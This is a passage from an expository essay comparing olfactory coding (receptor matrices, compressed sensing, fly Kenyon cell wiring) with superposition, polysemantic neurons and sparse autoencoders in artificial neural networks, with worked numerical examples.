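where $A$ is the response matrix. When $M$ is smaller than $N$, infinitely many lists $x$ fit the same readings, but very few of them may be sparse. Suppose two different mixtures of at most $K$ odorants gave the same readings. Subtracting one from the other would give a list with at most $2K$ nonzero entries for which every reading is zero. If every set of $2K$ columns of $A$ is independent, no such list exists, and the readings fix the mixture.

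The example with three receptors meets this condition for $K = 1$ because no two of its columns are proportional, so an observer could identify any single odorant at any strength. The condition fails for mixtures of two because three receptors cannot give four independent columns.

By this argument, 20 receptors could be enough for ten odorants. However, finding the answer by trial would mean searching about $3 \times 10^{33}$ possible sets of ten from 10,000. A practical method instead chooses the list that fits the readings and has the smallest sum of absolute values. With a suitably random matrix, it finds the right mixture with high probability when the number of receptors is roughly

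$$M \approx K\log\frac{N}{K}.$$

For $N = 10{,}000$ and $K = 10$, this gives $10 \times \ln 1{,}000$, or about 70, compared with about 400 receptor types in humans. The formula gives only an order of magnitude, because it omits a constant that depends on the matrix and on how reliable the recovery has to be.

With too few receptors, the method can return a plausible but wrong answer. In the small example, A and D together give the readings 1, 1 and 3. The list with the smallest sum that fits these readings is two-thirds of B, two-thirds of D and one-third of E, which totals 1.67, while the true mixture totals 2.

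Krishnamurthy, Hermundstad and colleagues (2022), in *Disorder and the Neural Representation of Complex Odors*, applied the method to Hallem and Carlson's recordings of 24 fly receptors and 110 odorants. They built artificial mixtures by adding up the recorded responses, then tried to recover the ingredients and their amounts. They recovered both almost perfectly for 67 percent of mixtures with up to five ingredients. The formula gives about 15 receptors for five ingredients, yet about a third of the mixtures still failed with 24, so the omitted constant matters. Even so, 400 receptors are nearly six times the 70 that the formula gives for ten ingredients out of 10,000.

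The researchers also compared the fly's matrix with alternatives. Shuffling its entries made no difference. A matrix in which each receptor responded equally to only five random odorants did much worse, and so did versions that kept only the strongest responses. Weak responses therefore carry useful information about mixtures, although Pfaffmann's labelled-line view of taste allowed the brain to disregard them. *Convergent motifs of early olfactory processing are recapitulated by layer-wise efficient coding* reaches a similar conclusion using a model whose receptors were optimized to transmit as much information as possible. Most of them came to respond to most odorants. Broad tuning may thus be an advantage, not just a side effect of how molecules bind.

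For real receptors, $y = Ax$ holds only approximately and mainly at low doses, because responses saturate and odorants compete for receptors. The theory also assumes a random matrix, but chemically similar odorants have similar columns, and a set of 10,000 odorants would contain many more close relatives than a panel of 110. Telling these relatives apart depends on small differences between readings, which noise can hide. The method also requires the observer to know the whole matrix, as does the calculation for competing odorants.

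Even if all the theory's assumptions held, people might not perceive the ingredients of what they smell. A suitable calculation could then recover them, but the brain may not perform it. Krishnamurthy and Hermundstad's group makes the same point about flies, and says that its test demanded more accuracy than behavior usually needs.

### Circuits for a whole mixture and for a single target

Some theorists have proposed circuits that would identify the odorants in a mixture without a lengthy calculation. In *A Robust Feedforward Model of the Olfactory System*, a receptor responds if at least one odorant that activates it is present. At the next stage, each Kenyon cell stands for one odorant and fires only when the receptors for that odorant are active together. This second rule resembles the one Hinton and colleagues used for words in 1986, where the network accepted an element of meaning only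 if all the active units supported it.

To estimate roughly how well this could work, suppose there are 400 receptor types and each odorant activates 20 of them at random. A mixture of ten odorants then activates about 40 percent of the receptors. The probability that it activates all 20 receptors of a given absent odorant is $0.4^{20}$, or about one in 100 million, so even with 10,000 possible odorants a false detection would be very unlikely. A mixture of 50 odorants activates about 92 percent of the receptors, and the circuit would wrongly detect about 2,000 odorants that aren't present.

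Locusts provide some evidence for such cells. Their individual Kenyon cells detect a single odorant much better than projection neurons do, and those that respond to an odorant often respond to mixtures containing it. But the fly doesn't have enough cells for the full scheme, which would need 10,000 cells with about 20 inputs each. With only six inputs per cell, a mixture of ten odorants would falsely trigger about 40 of the 10,000 detectors. A rule requiring every input would also miss an odorant whenever an antagonist silenced one of its receptors, so the threshold would have to allow for some missing inputs.

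An animal looking for food may not need to identify every odorant in a mixture. When only A, D and E could occur in the three-receptor example, the first and third readings were enough to find the amount of D, whatever the amounts of A and E. More generally, a cell can detect a target if its weights give a positive total for the target's column and zero for each background odorant's column. With 400 receptors and no noise, one set of weights could cancel up to 399 background odorants, as long as the target's column is not a combination of theirs.

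If the background odorants have columns similar to the target's, the cell needs large weights of opposite sign to cancel them, and these weights magnify noise. This would explain why Rokni's mice made more errors when the background activated the same glomeruli as the target. Olsen, Bhandawat and Wilson simulated similar cells, each of which uses a threshold to respond to its target without identifying anything else. But they allowed only positive weights and tested single stimuli, so their results do not show how well the cells would find a target in a mixture.

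### An algorithm based on the fly

The fly's circuit has also given computer scientists a method for similarity search, which means finding the items in a large collection that most resemble a given one. Dasgupta, Stevens and Navlakha (2017), in *A neural algorithm for a fundamental computing problem*, observed that the circuit works like locality-sensitive hashing, a known technique that gives similar items similar short tags so that a computer can compare tags instead of full items. The usual version computes a tag by multiplying the item's list of numbers by a dense random matrix with few rows.

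The fly's version makes the list longer. It first shifts the inputs so that every item has the same average, which corresponds to normalization. Each of many output units then adds up a small random selection of the inputs. Finally, the algorithm keeps the roughly 5 percent of units with the highest totals, which form the tag, and sets the rest to zero.

With 50 inputs and 2,000 units that each sample six of them, the middle step takes about 12,000 additions, whereas a dense matrix of the same size would need 100,000 multiplications. Keeping a fixed percentage of the most active units also means the tag doesn't depend on the overall strength of the input, because doubling all the inputs leaves the same units on top.

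Dasgupta and colleagues tested the method on four standard datasets, including handwritten digits, image features and lists of numbers that represent words. They took 10,000 items from each and compared every item with every other to find its true nearest neighbors. The fly's strategies improved the search. This is good evidence that random expansion followed by strong inhibition preserves similarity, even for data unrelated to smell. The result cannot show that the fly's own wiring is random, because the researchers built random connections into the algorithm.

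### Biased wiring

The best early evidence for random wiring came from a study of 200 Kenyon cells, one from each of 200 flies. The researchers identified about half the inputs to each cell. Some glomeruli supplied more inputs than others, but the researchers found no preferred combinations.

In *Structured sampling of olfactory input by the fly mushroom body*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2022) traced 7,102 inputs to 1,356 Kenyon cells in electron microscope images of a whole fly brain. Glomeruli that respond mainly to food odors supplied an average of 163 of these inputs each, compared with 100 for the others. Inputs from certain food-related glomeruli also met on the same Kenyon cells more often than expected by chance. When the researchers cut their data down to the size of the earlier study, they could no longer detect this pattern, so the two studies do not really conflict.

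Much of the pattern seems to come from anatomy. Axons from the most favored group of glomeruli lie close together, so nearby Kenyon cells are likely to receive input from several of them. This group supplied 1,916 inputs. A model that assigned connections at random across the whole region predicted about 1,422, while a model that assigned each connection at random to one of the five nearest terminals predicted 1,891.

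In a simulated task, the fly's real wiring was worse than uniform random wiring at separating odors, except when all the activity came through the favored inputs. Zheng and colleagues compare this arrangement to the fovea, the part of the retina with the sharpest vision. The fly may be better at telling food odors apart and worse at telling other odors apart, although the simulation left out much of the real circuit.

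Recordings suggest that the bias affects how the fly groups odors. *Restructuring of olfactory representations in the fly brain around odor relationships* (2023) reports that the mushroom body reorganizes the similarities between odors around relationships found in natural sources, whereas a random network should largely preserve the similarities that the receptors establish. *Biased connectivity shapes food odor categorization in the Drosophila mushroom body* (Chan, Kalle Kossio and Tavosanis, October 2026) reports that one main type of Kenyon cell separates food odors from other odors, a second type does so in part, and a third does not. In the paper's simulations, biased inputs accounted for most of the effect in the first type.

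*Biased projection neuron-Kenyon cell connectivity shapes odor representations and learning* (August 2026) links the bias to what flies learn. Its apparent preprint, *Connectivity biases generate a learning hierarchy in the Drosophila mushroom body*, reports that some types of projection neuron connect to Kenyon cells up to 15 times as often as others. It describes each cell's wiring as random, with some inputs more likely than others. Zheng and Li's group found more structure than that. Some inputs still converged on the same cells unusually often after the researchers accounted for these differences in frequency.

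The better-connected inputs activated more Kenyon cells. Flies formed strong memories of odors that activated more than 20 percent of the cells, and learned poorly about those that activated fewer than 10 percent. The usual figure of 5 percent is therefore a poor guide to individual odors. Some odors are also much easier to learn about than others, which qualifies the idea that a fly can attach any value to any odor. The number of active cells isn't the only factor, because the projection neurons from one glomerulus, VL1, activate many Kenyon cells despite having few connections to them, and flies do not learn from that activity.

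## Since 2013: why single neurons in trained networks respond to several concepts

Researchers test artificial neurons much as Malnic tested sensory neurons, by presenting many inputs and recording the responses. With an image model, they can run thousands of pictures through the network and look at the ones that activate a neuron most. These pictures often have something in common, and in early studies researchers inferred that the neuron detects it.

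In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) tried the same procedure on random directions. They ranked pictures by a randomly weighted sum of the activations of all the neurons in a layer, instead of by one neuron's activation. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the top pictures for one neuron shared a rounded lower stroke, and those for a random direction shared strokes just as clearly. The result was similar in AlexNet, a classifier of photographs. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the meaning lies in the whole space of activations and that single neurons have no special status.

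Their evidence was a few rows of pictures judged by eye. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) instead counted the concepts that neurons matched. They used pictures in which people had outlined objects, parts, materials and colors, and checked whether the regions that most activated a neuron overlapped with the regions carrying a given label. Then they randomly rotated the axes of a 256-neuron layer of AlexNet. The rotation loses no information, because the next layer could undo it, but the number of distinct concepts that matched an axis fell by 80 percent. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) reports a significant drop in AlexNet networks trained on two different collections of pictures. In these networks, therefore, more concepts matched the neuron axes than matched randomly rotated ones. But a neuron could match several labels, and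 the count used only the best match, so a neuron that passed the test could still respond to other things.

### Cats, cars and dogs

Some neurons clearly responded to several concepts. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied individual neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 and found one that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. To test whether these share some subtle shape, as odorants that activate the same receptor often do, they generated images that would activate the neuron strongly. The images contained cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no common element.

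In one layer of the same network, a neuron detects cars by the position of windows above wheels. The next layer has no dedicated car neuron. Instead, the network spreads the car signal over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. It had already separated cars from dogs, so an inability to tell them apart can't explain the mixing. Olah and colleagues called this mixing superposition and suggested that it saves neurons. Later layers can still determine which one is present, as long as a car and a dog rarely appear together.

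Mixed neurons make a network much harder to analyze. If a neuron that responds to five concepts connects to another that responds to five, the single weight between them affects 25 pairs of concepts, and researchers can't attribute it to any one pair.

### When overlapping pays

In a real network nobody has a complete list of the features, so it is hard to prove that there are more of them than neurons. Elhage and colleagues avoided this problem in 2022 with a toy model whose features they chose themselves. Its input $x$ is a list of $n$ feature strengths. Each one is zero with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze the list into $m$ numbers, where $m$ is smaller than $n$, and then rebuild it:

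$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b).$$

Here $h$ is the compressed list, $b$ is a list of constants called biases, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. $W$ has the form of a response matrix, with a row for each hidden unit and a column for each feature, but training sets its entries, which can be negative. Column $W_i$ is the direction that represents feature $i$. The network reads feature $i$ by multiplying $h$ by the same column, so any other active feature disturbs the reading unless its direction is at right angles to $W_i$.

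Training minimizes the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance $I_i$:

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x_i')^2.$$

Without the ReLU, any overlap between two directions causes an error, whether it pushes a reading up or down, so the network does best to give each of the $m$ most important features its own dimension and drop the rest. The ReLU makes half of these errors harmless. If two features have opposite directions and only one is active, it pushes the other's reading below zero, and the ReLU resets that reading to zero, the correct value.

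The smallest case, in which two equally important features share one dimension, shows how sparsity determines whether features overlap. Each feature is active with probability $p = 1 - S$. The network can represent one feature and always output the average strength of the other, for an expected error of $p/3 - p^2/4$. Or it can point them in opposite directions, so that $h = x_1 - x_2$. Errors then arise only when both are active. Each reading is off by the smaller of the two strengths, and the expected error is $p^2/3$. When each feature is active a tenth of the time, the expected error is about 0.031 if one is dropped and 0.003 if they overlap. Overlapping gives the lower error whenever $p$ is below 4/7, or about 57 percent.

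This boundary also depends on the features' relative importance. If the second feature matters only a tenth as much as the first, overlapping them helps only when $p$ is below 16 percent, because the overlap also makes readings of the more important feature less accurate. Elhage and colleagues trained networks at many combinations of sparsity and importance and found sharp boundaries between three outcomes: the network left out the extra feature, overlapped it with the other, or used the dimension for it alone.

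### Five features in two dimensions

With five features of different importance and two dimensions, the network changes in a similar way as the features become sparser. When all the features are usually active, it keeps the two most important at right angles and drops the other three. At 80 percent sparsity it keeps four, in two opposite pairs. At 90 percent it keeps all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) also describes regular polygons in this model.

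Let the five directions have length 1 and lie 72° apart, numbered in order around the circle. The overlap between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.31 for neighbors and −0.81 for features 144° apart. Let every bias be −0.31, just enough to cancel the effect of one neighbor. The network then gives these readings:

| Fully active | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
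|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When feature 1 is active alone, its reading is $1 - 0.31 = 0.69$ and the other four are zero. The reading of 0.69 is too low, but longer directions and a proportionally larger bias would correct it. Even after this rescaling, the bias would still make a feature active at less than 0.31 of full strength read as zero.

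In the third row, the network misses features 1 and 3, which are present, and wrongly detects feature 2. Features 1 and 3 are 144° apart and nearly cancel each other, so each has a reading of $1 - 0.81 - 0.31$, which is negative and becomes zero. Feature 2 lies between them and picks up 0.31 from each, so it still reads 0.31 after the bias.

A better readout could not fix this. The directions of features 1 and 3 add up to exactly 0.62 times the direction of feature 2, so $h$ is the same whether features 1 and 3 are fully active or feature 2 is active at 0.62. The three-receptor example had the same kind of ambiguity, since two different mixtures gave identical readings.

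The arrangement is worthwhile only because such pairs are rare. If each feature is active a tenth of the time, 59 percent of inputs have no active features, 33 percent have exactly one, and under 4 percent have exactly two that are 144° apart. If each feature were active half the time, the last figure would be about 16 percent, and most of the remaining inputs would have three or more active features or a pair of neighbors.

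The hidden units in this network are also polysemantic. If feature 1 lies along the first axis, the first hidden unit responds to the five features with strengths 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The second responds to every feature except feature 1. Rotating the pentagon would change these numbers but not the output, because no ReLU acts on $h$ and its axes are not privileged.

Elhage and colleagues suspected that such neat shapes were at least partly peculiar to the toy model, and said it was very unclear what would generalize to real networks. Their experiment still shows that ordinary training can produce superposition when features are sparse.

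### How many features can be active at once?

The pentagon can handle any single feature but not every pair. In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) worked out how this limit grows as layers get larger. For simplicity, they treated each feature as either on or off, and asked when the readings are positive for exactly the features that are on.

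One of their examples packs 50 features into 25 dimensions so that every two directions overlap by either 1/7 or −1/7. No other arrangement of 50 directions has a smaller largest overlap. Suppose $k$ features are on. In the worst case, all of them push the reading of an absent feature up, to $k/7$ before the bias. For a feature that is present, the other $k-1$ may all pull its reading down, to $1 - (k-1)/7$. A single bias can separate present from absent features only if

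$$\frac{k}{7} < 1 - \frac{k-1}{7},$$

which means that $k$ can be at most 3. Yet Ivanitskiy and colleagues also show a set of six active features that the same layer reads correctly. The positive and negative overlaps in that set partly cancel, as they usually do.

This difference between the worst case and the typical case becomes large in wide layers. With $d$ dimensions and a good arrangement of directions, the number of active features that a layer can always read correctly grows roughly as $\sqrt{d}$. If the active features are chosen at random, the layer can read them correctly with high probability as long as their average number stays below a limit on the order of $d/\log n$. For $n = 1{,}000{,}000$ features in $d = 10{,}000$ dimensions, the two limits are 100 and about 700 active features, ignoring constant factors. Superposition can therefore work well on ordinary inputs and still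 fail on particular combinations of features.

The theorems assume a good arrangement of directions. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) examined which arrangements training produces. They gave the toy model 10,000 equally important features, of which 50 were active on average. In narrow layers, some features received directions of normal length and the rest received almost none, although nothing in the data distinguished the two groups. As the layer widened, the share of features with a direction rose smoothly to 100 percent.

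At every width, the network represented more features than it had dimensions. A large network can thus drop some features and overlap the others at the same time. The width it needs to represent all of them grows in proportion to

$$\bar{E}\,\log\frac{n}{\bar{E}},$$

where $\bar{E}$ is the average number of active features. This has the same form as the compressed-sensing estimate of how many receptors a nose needs. For 50 active features out of 10,000 it gives about 265, before an unknown constant. Well above this width, doubling the width roughly halves the error, and doubling the number of active features roughly quadruples it. When some features are more common than others, the common ones are more likely to get a direction.

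Both studies treat features as independent. In language, many features occur together or require similar outputs, so these formulas give only a rough idea of what a real model can hold.

### Mixed neurons without superposition

A layer can also have polysemantic neurons when it has fewer features than neurons, for example because the features do not line up with the neuron axes. Olah calls this a trivial kind of distributed representation.

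Composition can make a neuron appear to respond to several concepts. Suppose a network represents a red square by activating one neuron for red and another for square. The neuron for red also responds to red circles and red triangles, so it responds to one concept if the researcher lists colors and to several if the researcher lists colored shapes. The representation of each object is distributed because the object has several properties, even though no two features share a neuron.

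Olah argues that people who praise distributed representations often have both composition and superposition in mind, although the two compete for the same set of activity patterns. A fixed number of neurons can represent more features only if there are tighter limits on how those features combine. Ten on-off neurons, for example, have 1,024 patterns of activity. If features can occur in any combination, ten features use up all the patterns. If at most two features occur together, there are enough patterns for 44 features. If only one item is ever present, the same neurons can represent 1,024 unrelated items.

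The two codes also differ in what a later neuron can read from them. In the compositional code, a neuron can respond to everything red by taking input from one cell, including red shapes that never appeared in training. The densest code generally rules this out because it gives each colored shape an arbitrary pattern. A claim that distributed codes both generalize well and store more items than they have units therefore combines the advantages of two different codes. A network can partly mix the two. For example, it could represent green by activating neurons A and B together and square by activating D and E, with other overlapping pairs for other colors and shapes.

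Neurons can also become polysemantic because responding to several concepts improves the network's predictions. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) gives an example with one on-off neuron and four equally common situations, A, B, C and D, each followed by a different word. If the neuron fires only for A, the network predicts the next word perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise splits its prediction evenly among three words. Its average loss, the standard measure of error for language models, is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3$, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the network always splits its prediction between two words and the loss falls to $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, so training will favor a neuron that fires for both.

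This example involves no superposition, because the network does not represent A and B separately. It came from a failed attempt to build networks whose neurons each respond to a single concept. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which typically only one neuron was active at a time, which removes superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

### Feature-channel coding

Another possible cause is that training finds a mixed solution first. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, trained a small network on a logical task. The network received 16 on-off inputs, grouped into eight pairs, and had to output yes if both inputs in at least one pair were on. A neuron can check a pair by computing $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i + x_j - 1)$, which is 1 if both inputs are on and 0 otherwise. With 16 hidden neurons, the network could have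 used one for each pair and left eight idle.

Training produced an overlapping code instead. These are the neurons with positive connections from both inputs of three of the pairs, among the neurons that push the output toward yes:

| Inputs in the pair | Neurons in its code |
|---|---|
| 3 and 11 | 0, 4, 6, 10, 12, 15 |
| 9 and 13 | 0, 6, 8, 14 |
| 5 and 12 | 6, 8, 9, 10, 15 |

Neuron 6 belongs to all three codes, and neuron 4 responds to four of the eight pairs. The network still answers correctly because inputs from different pairs share few neurons. Inputs 3 and 11 jointly drive six neurons, while inputs 3 and 4, which belong to different pairs, jointly drive only neurons 0 and 4. Another neuron, which has a negative effect on the output, offsets the false signal from those two neurons.

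Adler and colleagues call such a set of neurons a feature channel. It is a combinatorial code like the code of smell, since each pair activates several neurons and each neuron responds to several pairs. Their account focuses on which neurons belong to a code, while the superposition account focuses on the angles between directions. The two are compatible, because codes with few neurons in common correspond to directions that are nearly at right angles. But the list of neurons also shows how the network computes its answer. By comparing columns of weights, the researchers could almost always work out which inputs formed pairs, provided the network had seen enough examples to learn the task.

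Adler and colleagues hypothesize that training produces overlapping codes because more of the possible solutions use them. There are about 519 million ways to give each of the eight pairs its own neuron, but about $10^{29}$ ways to give each pair a code of five neurons. Many of these solutions would have too much overlap to work, but if enough do work, training is far more likely to arrive at one of them and stay there. The count alone cannot prove the hypothesis, because training does not choose among solutions at random.

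The experiment nevertheless shows clearly that mixed neurons don't always result from a shortage of neurons. It also gives little evidence that overlap greatly increased what these networks could learn. In further tests with 16, 32 and 64 hidden neurons and four inputs per condition, training errors began to accumulate when the number of conditions reached the number of neurons. All these networks were tiny, and learning logical formulas is much simpler than predicting text.

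### Sparse autoencoders

If features lie along directions that do not match neurons, a researcher needs a way to find the directions. The most widely used method is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the activations of the first. It rewrites each activation vector $h$ as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary:

$$\hat{h} = b_d + \sum_i f_i\,d_i, \qquad f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(h-b_d)+b_e\big).$$

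Each $d_i$ is a direction of length 1, and $f_i$ is the strength with which the autoencoder uses it. $W_e$ holds weights and $b_d$ and $b_e$ are constants. The autoencoder learns all of these by minimizing

$$\lVert h-\hat{h}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i.$$

The first term measures how far the sum is from the activations. The second penalizes the total strength of the items, which pushes most of the strengths to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. No one specifies in advance what each item should mean.

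Like the fly's Kenyon cells, the autoencoder expands a dense signal into many rarely active units, but it learns its weights, while Kenyon cells sample their inputs largely at random. Bricken and colleagues chose it over more powerful methods for finding sparse codes partly because its calculation resembles that of a single network layer. A stronger method might recover features that the language model cannot use.

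"Towards Monosemanticity" (2023) applied dictionary learning to a language model with one layer of 512 neurons, using 8 billion activation vectors. It trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 items and studied one with 4,096 in detail. One item in that dictionary responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13 percent of the training text. The text is Arabic script 81 percent of the time when the item is active at all, and 98 percent of the time when it is strongly active. Removing the item from the activations made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters, so the model was using it.

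Someone examining the model one neuron at a time would not have found this feature, because at least 27 neurons contribute noticeably to its direction, and the neuron whose activity follows it most closely responds to a mixture of non-English languages. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda repeated the work on another one-layer model and found that about 92 percent of the dictionary's directions involved more than ten neurons.

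Bricken and colleagues studied the Arabic item closely because it was easy to test. For a fairer comparison, one of them rated 162 neurons and dictionary items on how well a single explanation fitted their activity, without knowing which were which. The median score was 12 for the dictionary items and 0 for the neurons, meaning the rater could not suggest what a typical neuron responded to. The team also trained a separate autoencoder on a model whose weights they had shuffled. Apart from items for single words, it found little that was interpretable, so the features reflect what the model has learned as well as patterns in the text.

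The dictionary misses some of what the layer contributes. When the researchers replaced the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction of them, the model kept 79 percent of the improvement in prediction that the layer provides. With a dictionary of 131,072 items, it kept 94.5 percent.

### Dictionary size and practical tests

Larger dictionaries are more accurate, but they also contain different features. A dictionary of 512 items had one that responded to base64, a way of writing computer data as text. A dictionary of 4,096 had three, and one of 16,384 had many more. One large dictionary had over a hundred items that responded mainly to the word "the", each in a different kind of text. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting. They allow that "how many features does a model have?" may be a question with no answer.

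The penalty term could cause some of this by itself. Suppose a model represents "the" and "physics" along two directions at right angles, and both are active with strength 1. An autoencoder can use an item for each, at a penalty of $2\lambda$, or reproduce the same activations with a single item that points halfway between them, with a strength of $\sqrt{2}$ and a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. The penalty is therefore lower when the autoencoder turns a compositional code into a list of combinations. Bricken and colleagues recognize this risk but think that many combined features are real, because the words likely to follow "the" in a physics text are more specific than the separate effects of "the" and "physics" would suggest.

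The penalty also distorts the strengths. If a feature's true strength is $a$ and no other feature is active, the autoencoder minimizes $(a-f)^2 + \lambda f$, which gives $f = a - \lambda/2$. It therefore underestimates the strength of every active feature and misses any feature whose strength is below $\lambda/2$.

By 2025, researchers had begun to judge sparse autoencoders by whether they helped with practical tasks. In March of that year, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that a linear probe detected harmful intent in users' requests better than classifiers that used a sparse autoencoder's features. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the raw activations, fitted to labelled examples. The difference was clearest on requests unlike the training examples, and the team made sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

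This is strong evidence against relying on a dictionary for that task, where labelled examples are available. It doesn't count against the idea that features are directions, because a linear probe works by finding a direction. The probe's success suggests that the model represents something close to harmful intent as a direction. The dictionary may have split the concept among many items or lost part of it in the activity it failed to reproduce. However, a dictionary can find concepts that no one has thought to label, which a probe cannot do.

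Adler and colleagues also object that a sparse autoencoder is a new network that approximates the original. Circuits built from its items show which features influenced which others on a particular input, but not what function the original network computes or how its weights compute it. With feature-channel coding, researchers can read this directly from the weights, but so far only in networks far smaller than a language model.

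### Features that form curves

A dictionary of separate directions fits some features badly, even in principle. Ivanitskiy and colleagues note recent findings that some interpretable features have a more complicated geometry than a single direction. For example, some language models arrange the days of the week around a circle. Each day's position on the circle needs two coordinates, and neither has a natural meaning alone.

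Seven dictionary items could cover the seven days exactly. But suppose a model represents something continuous in this way, such as the angle of a line. With eight evenly spaced items and only one active at a time, the autoencoder's error can be as large as 38 percent of the circle's radius. The largest error falls to 20 percent with 16 items and 5 percent with 64. The autoencoder could instead combine two neighboring items to reach any point between them, but with eight items, the penalty for this is up to 8 percent higher than for one item pointing straight at the target. Either way, a larger dictionary always does better, so the autoencoder keeps splitting the circle into more "features" as the dictionary grows, although the model has only one circle.

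Bricken and colleagues had suggested in 2023 that such shapes might explain why their features kept splitting. If so, neighboring dictionary items mark points on a curve, and a researcher has to study them together to see what the model represents. Ivanitskiy and colleagues point out that sparse methods can still help, by finding the local structure of a curved feature or by using dictionary items with more than one dimension.

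## Does the code of smell predict that network units will not match concepts?

Here is the argument from noses to networks, written out as premises and a conclusion:

1. The system represents more things than it has units.
2. Only a few of those things are present at once.
3. Later stages read many units together.
4. Therefore single units need not match single things.

This version is a reconstruction, although several researchers have argued along similar lines. Ivanitskiy and colleagues describe artificial networks in nearly the same terms, with far fewer active features than neurons and far fewer neurons than features. They suggest that this capacity for compression may help explain the success of both biological and artificial networks. In the thesis *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks*, Bricken (2025) reasons from networks to brains instead, arguing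 that the conditions that make superposition useful in AI models probably exist in brains too, where neuroscientists have long discussed them as "population coding". Deshpande (2026), in *Olfactory-Inspired Sparse Combinatorial Coding for Low-Resource Named Entity Recognition*, models a language network on the layout of the nose, which is different from predicting what other networks will learn.

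### The premises in a nose and in a network

Humans have about 400 types of smell receptor, but food alone contains more than 10,000 odorants, so the nose has far fewer units than odorants to detect. It is harder to compare the number of units and features in a trained network, because nobody has a complete list of its features and larger dictionaries keep splitting them. The best evidence that a network also has more features than units is how specific some features are. Bricken describes a dictionary item, from a model with only 512 neurons, that responds to "pone", an abbreviation of the journal name *PLOS ONE* in citations. It is active on about 0.02 percent of the text. Two models trained from different random starting points both had such an item, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one dictionary. A model that represents something so minor very probably represents more than 512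 things.

Natural odors are mostly sparse, according to *A Robust Feedforward Model of the Olfactory System*. Even in coffee, a few compounds dominate. In a language model, many features are clearly rare, but many can still be active at once. If a model had 100,000 features and each was active on 0.1 percent of words, an average word would activate 100 of them, and whether that is few depends on the width of the layer.

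Later stages in both systems combine input from many units. A Kenyon cell in the fly takes input from about six projection neurons, and Deshpande cites studies estimating that a cell in the mammalian piriform cortex receives roughly 30 to 100 inputs. In a standard network layer, each neuron has a weight for every number it receives. But what a later stage can extract depends on the calculation it performs. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a version of the toy model in which two features, each either on or off, share one dimension. A readout with a ReLU becomes nearly perfect as the features become rarer, but a plain weighted sum can explain only half the variation in either feature, however rare they are.

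The choice of readout method matters more as more features become active. The layer's width must grow almost with the square of the number of features active at once if a single fixed weighted-sum readout is to recover every combination of them. If the method instead searches for the sparsest explanation, the width can grow in proportion to that number. Doubling the number of active features therefore requires nearly four times the width for the weighted sum and about twice the width for the search. A network layer applies a simple function after its weighted sums, which gives it more power than the sums alone, but it does not carry out a full search.

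A later stage can also compute with mixed units without first separating them. Shi and colleagues describe a construction by Hänni and colleagues in which each neuron connects to a random subset of on-off inputs and fires when at least two of them are on. A readout detects whether a particular pair is on by averaging the neurons that connect to both, and no neuron is dedicated to that pair. Like the mushroom body, the design uses random sampling and thresholds. But Hänni and colleagues chose the weights themselves, and the guarantee applies to enormous networks. For a million inputs, one factor in the formula for the required width is about 25 billion.

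### "Need not" is as far as the premises go

If there are more odorants than receptor types, and every odorant activates at least one type, some types must respond to more than one odorant. But this doesn't mean that most of them do. Suppose a nose has 400 receptor types and must distinguish 10,000 odorants, presented one at a time at a standard strength. 386 of the types could respond to one odorant each. The other 14 have 16,383 possible patterns with at least one type active, enough to give each of the remaining 9,614 odorants its own pattern. Distinguishing mixtures would require more shared receptors, but the premises still don't determine how many.

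A system can also avoid the problem by not representing everything. Elhage and colleagues' toy model drops features that are too common or too unimportant to be worth the interference. Similarly, a nose may have no receptor for some molecules.

Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition, in layers with room for every feature. Shi and colleagues cite work by Lecomte and colleagues on how this happens. Random starting weights can place several features on the same neuron, and a training penalty that favors sparse activity can then keep them there. Finding a polysemantic neuron in a network therefore does not confirm that the premises hold for that network.

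The code of smell shows only that network units need not match concepts. To predict that they will not, we would also need to know which of the workable codes training produces, and the best evidence on that comes from trained networks, including one trained on smell.

### A network trained to classify odors

In October 2021, Peter Wang, Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues published an experiment that tested what a network learns from ordinary training on a problem like the fly's. *Artificial networks learn to smell like the brain* (Michalowski, 2021) describes the network. It had an input layer representing the fly's sensory neurons, a smaller compression layer representing its projection neurons, and a larger expansion layer representing its Kenyon cells. The numbers of neurons matched those of the fly, but the connections had no structure at the start. The researchers trained the network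 to assign simulated odors, including mixtures, to categories.

Within minutes, each compression unit was taking input from only one type of input neuron, and so from a single receptor type. Each expansion unit mixed the signals of about six compression units, apparently at random. Six is also the average in the fly, and Yang pointed out that the number could have been anything from one to 50.

Training can therefore produce units that each match one receptor type, even when it starts from mixed connections. These units do not match odors. When a receptor type responds to many odorants, so does its compression unit, so a researcher would find one meaning per unit when labeling units by receptor type but several when labeling them by odor. In the expansion layer, even labeling by receptor type does not give one meaning per unit. Whether a network has aligned units thus depends on the layer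 and the set of labels used.

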